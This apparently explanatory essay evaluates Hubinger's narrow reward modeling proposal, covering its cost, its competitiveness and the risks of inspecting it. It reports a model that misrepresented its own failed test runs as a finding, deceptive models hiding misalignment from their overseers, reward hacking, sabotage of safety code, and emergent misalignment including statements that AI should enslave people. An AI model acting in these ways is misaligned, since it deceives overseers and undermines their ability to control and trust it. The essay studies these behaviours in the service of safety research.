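Developers of the most capable models now have to make this kind of judgment about real systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in the models covered. It gives four arguments, based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these models and its assessment of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that was good at deceiving its developers could undermine several of them at once.

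METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

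Cotra (2026) argues more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game the benchmark. Both assessments concern general-purpose models. A narrow agent might well be safer, but if METR's reasoning carries over, that would be because it can do less, and inspecting it would add little to its safety.

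### A dispute over trust

Readers of Hubinger's post disagreed about how the proposal compares with the other ten. One commenter graded all eleven on whether they would trust the resulting system in unfamiliar domains. Narrow reward modeling got a "medium", and only microscope AI got a higher grade. Another commenter replied that narrow reward modeling seemed to be one of the least trustworthy proposals, because it lacks adversarial training and the recursive safety checks in which AI helps people oversee AI.

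The first commenter answered that recursion wasn't worth the trouble, since it would select for systems that score well on the selection process, and in the limit those systems would be bad. This is a weak reason to prefer the narrow proposal, because that proposal also selects an agent for its score. The commenter conceded that the term "narrow reward modeling" might be hiding important unsolved problems and that its vagueness made it easier to be hopeful, so the rating partly reflects what the proposal leaves unspecified.

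Recursive checks have their own problem, though, which another reader raised about a different proposal. Suppose a model suddenly realizes that its goals differ from people's and decides to hide this. An earlier version of the model, helping a person inspect it, might realize the same thing and help hide it. Hubinger replied that such a model is already dangerous before the realization, because it is going to become deceptive. A person working alone avoids the risk of a deceptive helper, but would still have to recognize that the model is dangerous before there was any deception to find.

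## Could it compete on training cost and usefulness?

Even developers who trusted the inspection would need to know whether the method was affordable. Hubinger thought this depended on how efficiently reward modeling trains AI systems for poorly defined tasks compared with imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, a model copies human demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, it infers a reward from human behavior. In 2020 he found it "quite uncertain" which approach would do best.

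He did see one major advantage in reward modeling, which is that it needs human feedback but no demonstrations. Feedback may be easier to obtain and more reliable than demonstrations. Most people can say which of two attempts at a backflip by a simulated robot looks better, but hardly anyone could steer the robot's joints through one. A developer who has demonstrations can still use them to build a first reward model, then refine it with feedback.

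A reader of Hubinger's post doubted that feedback is a richer signal than demonstrations, since a demonstration shows the whole behavior and an evaluation may be a single yes or no. Hubinger replied that evaluation is often richer in practice, citing reinforcement learning compared with copying behavior. He also pointed out that imitation reproduces a person's strategy along with their values, whereas an agent trained on a learned reward may find strategies the person would never think of. Searching for new strategies makes reward modeling more competitive, but it also leads agents to find flaws in their reward models.

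### The objection from self-play

Another reader thought that no method relying on human feedback could compete. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level within a day. The reader couldn't see how a chess program that needed a person to judge every move could match that.

In reward modeling, people don't have to judge every move, because the reward model supplies most of the scores. But the objection still applies to tasks like chess, where a rule determines who won. Self-play has no such rule for a task like writing a considerate letter.

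Someone replied that a model could learn what actions lead to from experimental data alone, while people judged only how desirable the outcomes were. They expected serious trouble with this, because people are used to judging consequences and desirability together and would find it hard to give feedback on only one. They added that a "real but expensive" solution would still be a big improvement on having none. That is true for safety research, but it doesn't make the method competitive, since a developer with a small lead may be unable to pay for it.

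### What developers did next

OpenAI soon showed that reward modeling could be cheap. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score highly on it. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

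Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is what a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second completes in a day. The original training of GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so reinforcement learning added less than 2% to the computation. This figure doesn't include the contractors' wages.

InstructGPT only partly supports Hubinger's optimism about cost. OpenAI used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts before it turned to rankings. But it trained a single reward model for everything users might ask, so InstructGPT's success is weak evidence about training a separate one for each task.

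Developers have since found ways to use less human feedback, such as having an AI model compare outputs instead of people. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested this on summarization. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to a baseline's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human comparisons, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

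Another approach replaces the overall verdict with a written rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a language model grade answers against rubrics written for each question. On a set of medical questions, training on these grades led to scores more than a quarter higher than training on a simple numerical rating. Rubrics still take human work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye used rubrics to score AI models on jobs done at their research group, Epoch AI, and found this more laborious than running most standard benchmarks.

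For mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers by machine instead of relying on human judgment. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero using rules that checked whether an answer was correct and in the right format. The model's accuracy on a competition for strong high school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model here because the agent might exploit it during large-scale training, and because retraining it would use more computing power and complicate the process. The second reason is also a direct objection to Hubinger's design, since its reward model must keep learning.

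But DeepSeek used reward models again for the final version of R1, to capture people's preferences on qualities such as helpfulness, where it had no rule to apply. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, combined the approaches in *Kimi K2* (2025). Its model judged its own open-ended answers against rubrics, and the developers kept improving the judge with results from tasks a machine could check. This resembles Hubinger's idea of training the reward model and the agent together, except that much of the correction does not come from a person.

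Where such a check exists, it can also train a better agent than a learned reward does, as in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment. Hubinger was right to be uncertain in 2020, since no single method proved best. Human-trained reward models remain useful for the poorly defined tasks he had in mind, but even there they now compete with cheaper graders.

### The price of inspection

All of these figures concern the reward. In his assessment of the seventh proposal, Hubinger does not estimate the other large expense, which is having a person examine two networks with transparency tools.

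An example with invented numbers shows why inspection could matter more than comparisons. Suppose the reward model needs 50,000 comparisons at five seconds each, or about 69 hours of human time. Suppose also that the developer pauses training 100 times, and at each pause one person spends eight hours inspecting the reward model while another spends eight hours inspecting the agent. Inspection then takes 1,600 hours, about 23 times as long as the comparisons. Even if the inspectors work in shifts around the clock, training is paused for 800 hours, which is more than a month. A developer could hire more people to make comparisons faster, but the pauses would shorten its lead over competitors by their full length.

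Inspecting the model less often would lower the cost of training, but it would leave more time between inspections for deception to develop unseen. Training could also continue during an inspection, but the results would then apply to an earlier version of the model.

Hubinger discusses such costs under two other proposals. In one, an overseer inspects the model at intervals, and the method becomes uncompetitive if training rarely produces a model transparent enough to pass. In the other, the developer trains the model directly on the overseer's judgment, which may require much more oversight in total but makes the model more likely to pass. Both points seem to apply to narrow reward modeling, where humans do all the inspection. The automated investigators that Sheshadri and colleagues tested would reduce the cost of inspection, but using them would depart from Hubinger's design.

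### Would narrow systems be enough?

Hubinger describes a tradeoff in performance competitiveness. A narrow agent relies less on generalization (applying what it learned to new kinds of situations), which may be unreliable or even malign, but the developer gets only a narrow system. If the agent's rewards also had to be myopic, it would suit even fewer tasks. He thinks the importance of these limits depends on whether truly general systems are feasible and whether the economy needs them.

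A narrow system can still be very valuable. Hubinger argues this for STEM AI, since success in a field such as protein folding or nanotechnology might be worth more than any other form of advanced AI. STEM AI can't help align later systems, because its safety comes from not modeling people. Hubinger says it is the only one of the eleven proposals with that limitation, so a developer could in principle give a narrow agent alignment research as its one task. The commenter who rated narrow reward modeling "medium" for trust rated it "high" for how well it would compete in a race to take over the world, a grade that only two other proposals received.

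For a fuller treatment, Hubinger refers readers to *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler questions the assumption that very capable AI must be a single agent with broad goals. Companies build AI to perform particular services, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and each has a bounded job and limited resources. Developing AI is itself a collection of such services. As companies automate that work, they can produce new services faster and for more kinds of tasks, until they can supply one for almost any task on demand. Together, the services would do everything people expect of a general agent. Each improvement could even speed up later ones without any one system rewriting itself, because the improvement would happen in the development process.

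If Drexler is right, narrow reward modeling could be performance competitive after all, since a developer would train a separate agent for each job. The main objection is that some jobs offer too little to train on. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) gives the example of running a company. A chief executive's decisions may take years to show results, so nobody can give an AI system millions of attempts at the job with feedback on each. A system that did the job well would more likely have learned general skills on other tasks and applied them to this one. Hubinger's narrow agent is designed to avoid that kind of generalization.

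Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures* calls the general alternative "human feedback on diverse tasks". A developer trains one powerful network on many hard tasks at once, from programming to writing novels, using reinforcement learning on human feedback and other measures of performance. The article presents this as the most straightforward route to transformative AI that would need very little new technique.

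### General and specialized systems in late 2026

The leading developers built general-purpose models, which now do many kinds of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one model that fills out online forms, analyzes scientific data, builds websites and troubleshoots software. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

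In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's newest public model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. His definition leaves out physical work and dealing with people, so it wouldn't cover the table-cleaning robot.

Full jobs are still harder. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. Hong and colleagues reported that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet, which was too little to hand over the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A month later, Hong tested the successors of both leaders and four other models in *How good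 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and still none reached the employee standard.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that called for judgment. One chart-making task had become so easy for Fable 5.1 that the researchers removed it from the test, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Work is passing to AI one task at a time, roughly as Drexler expected, but the same general model does each one, so the services he described needn't be separate systems.

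Specialized systems still have an edge in some technical fields. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reported that 35 of 322 proteins based on shapes designed by GPT-6.2, or about 11%, attached to their targets. BindCraft, a dedicated program described in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues, 2025), had success rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the target. The comparison is rough because the targets differed, but GPT-6.2, a general model, is near the bottom of that range. In weather forecasting, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began operating a dedicated neural network in February 2025, and it beat the center's physics-based model on many measures.

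These successes don't support Hubinger's proposal much. BindCraft builds on a network that learned from known protein structures, and the weather network learned from records of past weather. Neither needed a person to say what good work looks like. Narrow training has done best where the right answers are already on record, but reward modeling is meant for tasks without such records. On those tasks, a general model has an advantage because it knows a great deal about what people usually want.

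Price may be a better argument for narrow systems. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observed in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to justify using for many tasks. A small model that does one job adequately could be used for such tasks instead, if it gets enough use to spread out the cost of training and inspecting it.

Running costs also bear on whether Hubinger's two kinds of competitiveness are really distinct. One commenter defended the distinction because a developer pays for training once but suffers from poor performance continually. Another conceded that any single model eventually stops improving, but noted that a bigger budget buys a bigger model, as with GPT-3 after GPT-2, so training cost still limits performance. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had already divided competitiveness differently, into performance,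 cost and date. A commenter on that post suggested that cost and date together roughly match Hubinger's training competitiveness, because the cost of creating a system should matter far more for control of the future than the cost of running it. That may hold for a race to build the first very powerful system, but running costs deserve separate attention for everyday work, where customers compare prices.

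### Is narrow training safer?

Narrowness makes a model less useful but is supposed to make it safer. Experiments on "emergent misalignment" complicate this. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the further-trained model's rate was about 6%.

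Training on the same insecure code produced almost no misaligned answers when the user in the examples requested it for a computer security class, so the code alone doesn't explain the result. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would insert a vulnerability without being asked.

Later work found the effect with other data and training methods. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) produced it by rewarding a model for wrong answers in reinforcement learning. They also found that a few hundred good examples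 were enough to reverse the misalignment, so it may be easy to repair once someone notices it.

All of these researchers started with general models and trained them further on narrow data. A general model can already imitate many characters, and narrow training can change which one it imitates. A network trained only to clean tables would not have learned other characters or views about enslaving people. The experiments therefore don't show whether a system trained on a single task from the start would be safer.

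A developer in 2026 would have strong reasons to start from a general model, because it can already interpret instructions and recognize much of what people want. Training from scratch would preserve the safety benefit of narrowness but give up most of that head start. Hubinger doesn't say which approach he has in mind.

His halting rule might make the cheaper option workable. A coding agent that halted whenever someone asked it about politics would never give the alarming answers that Betley's team collected. But misalignment can also appear within the task. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, including Hubinger, studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a general model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating was possible. As it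 learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. A detector trained on programming tasks might have classified that request as familiar, in which case the halting rule would not have stopped the model.
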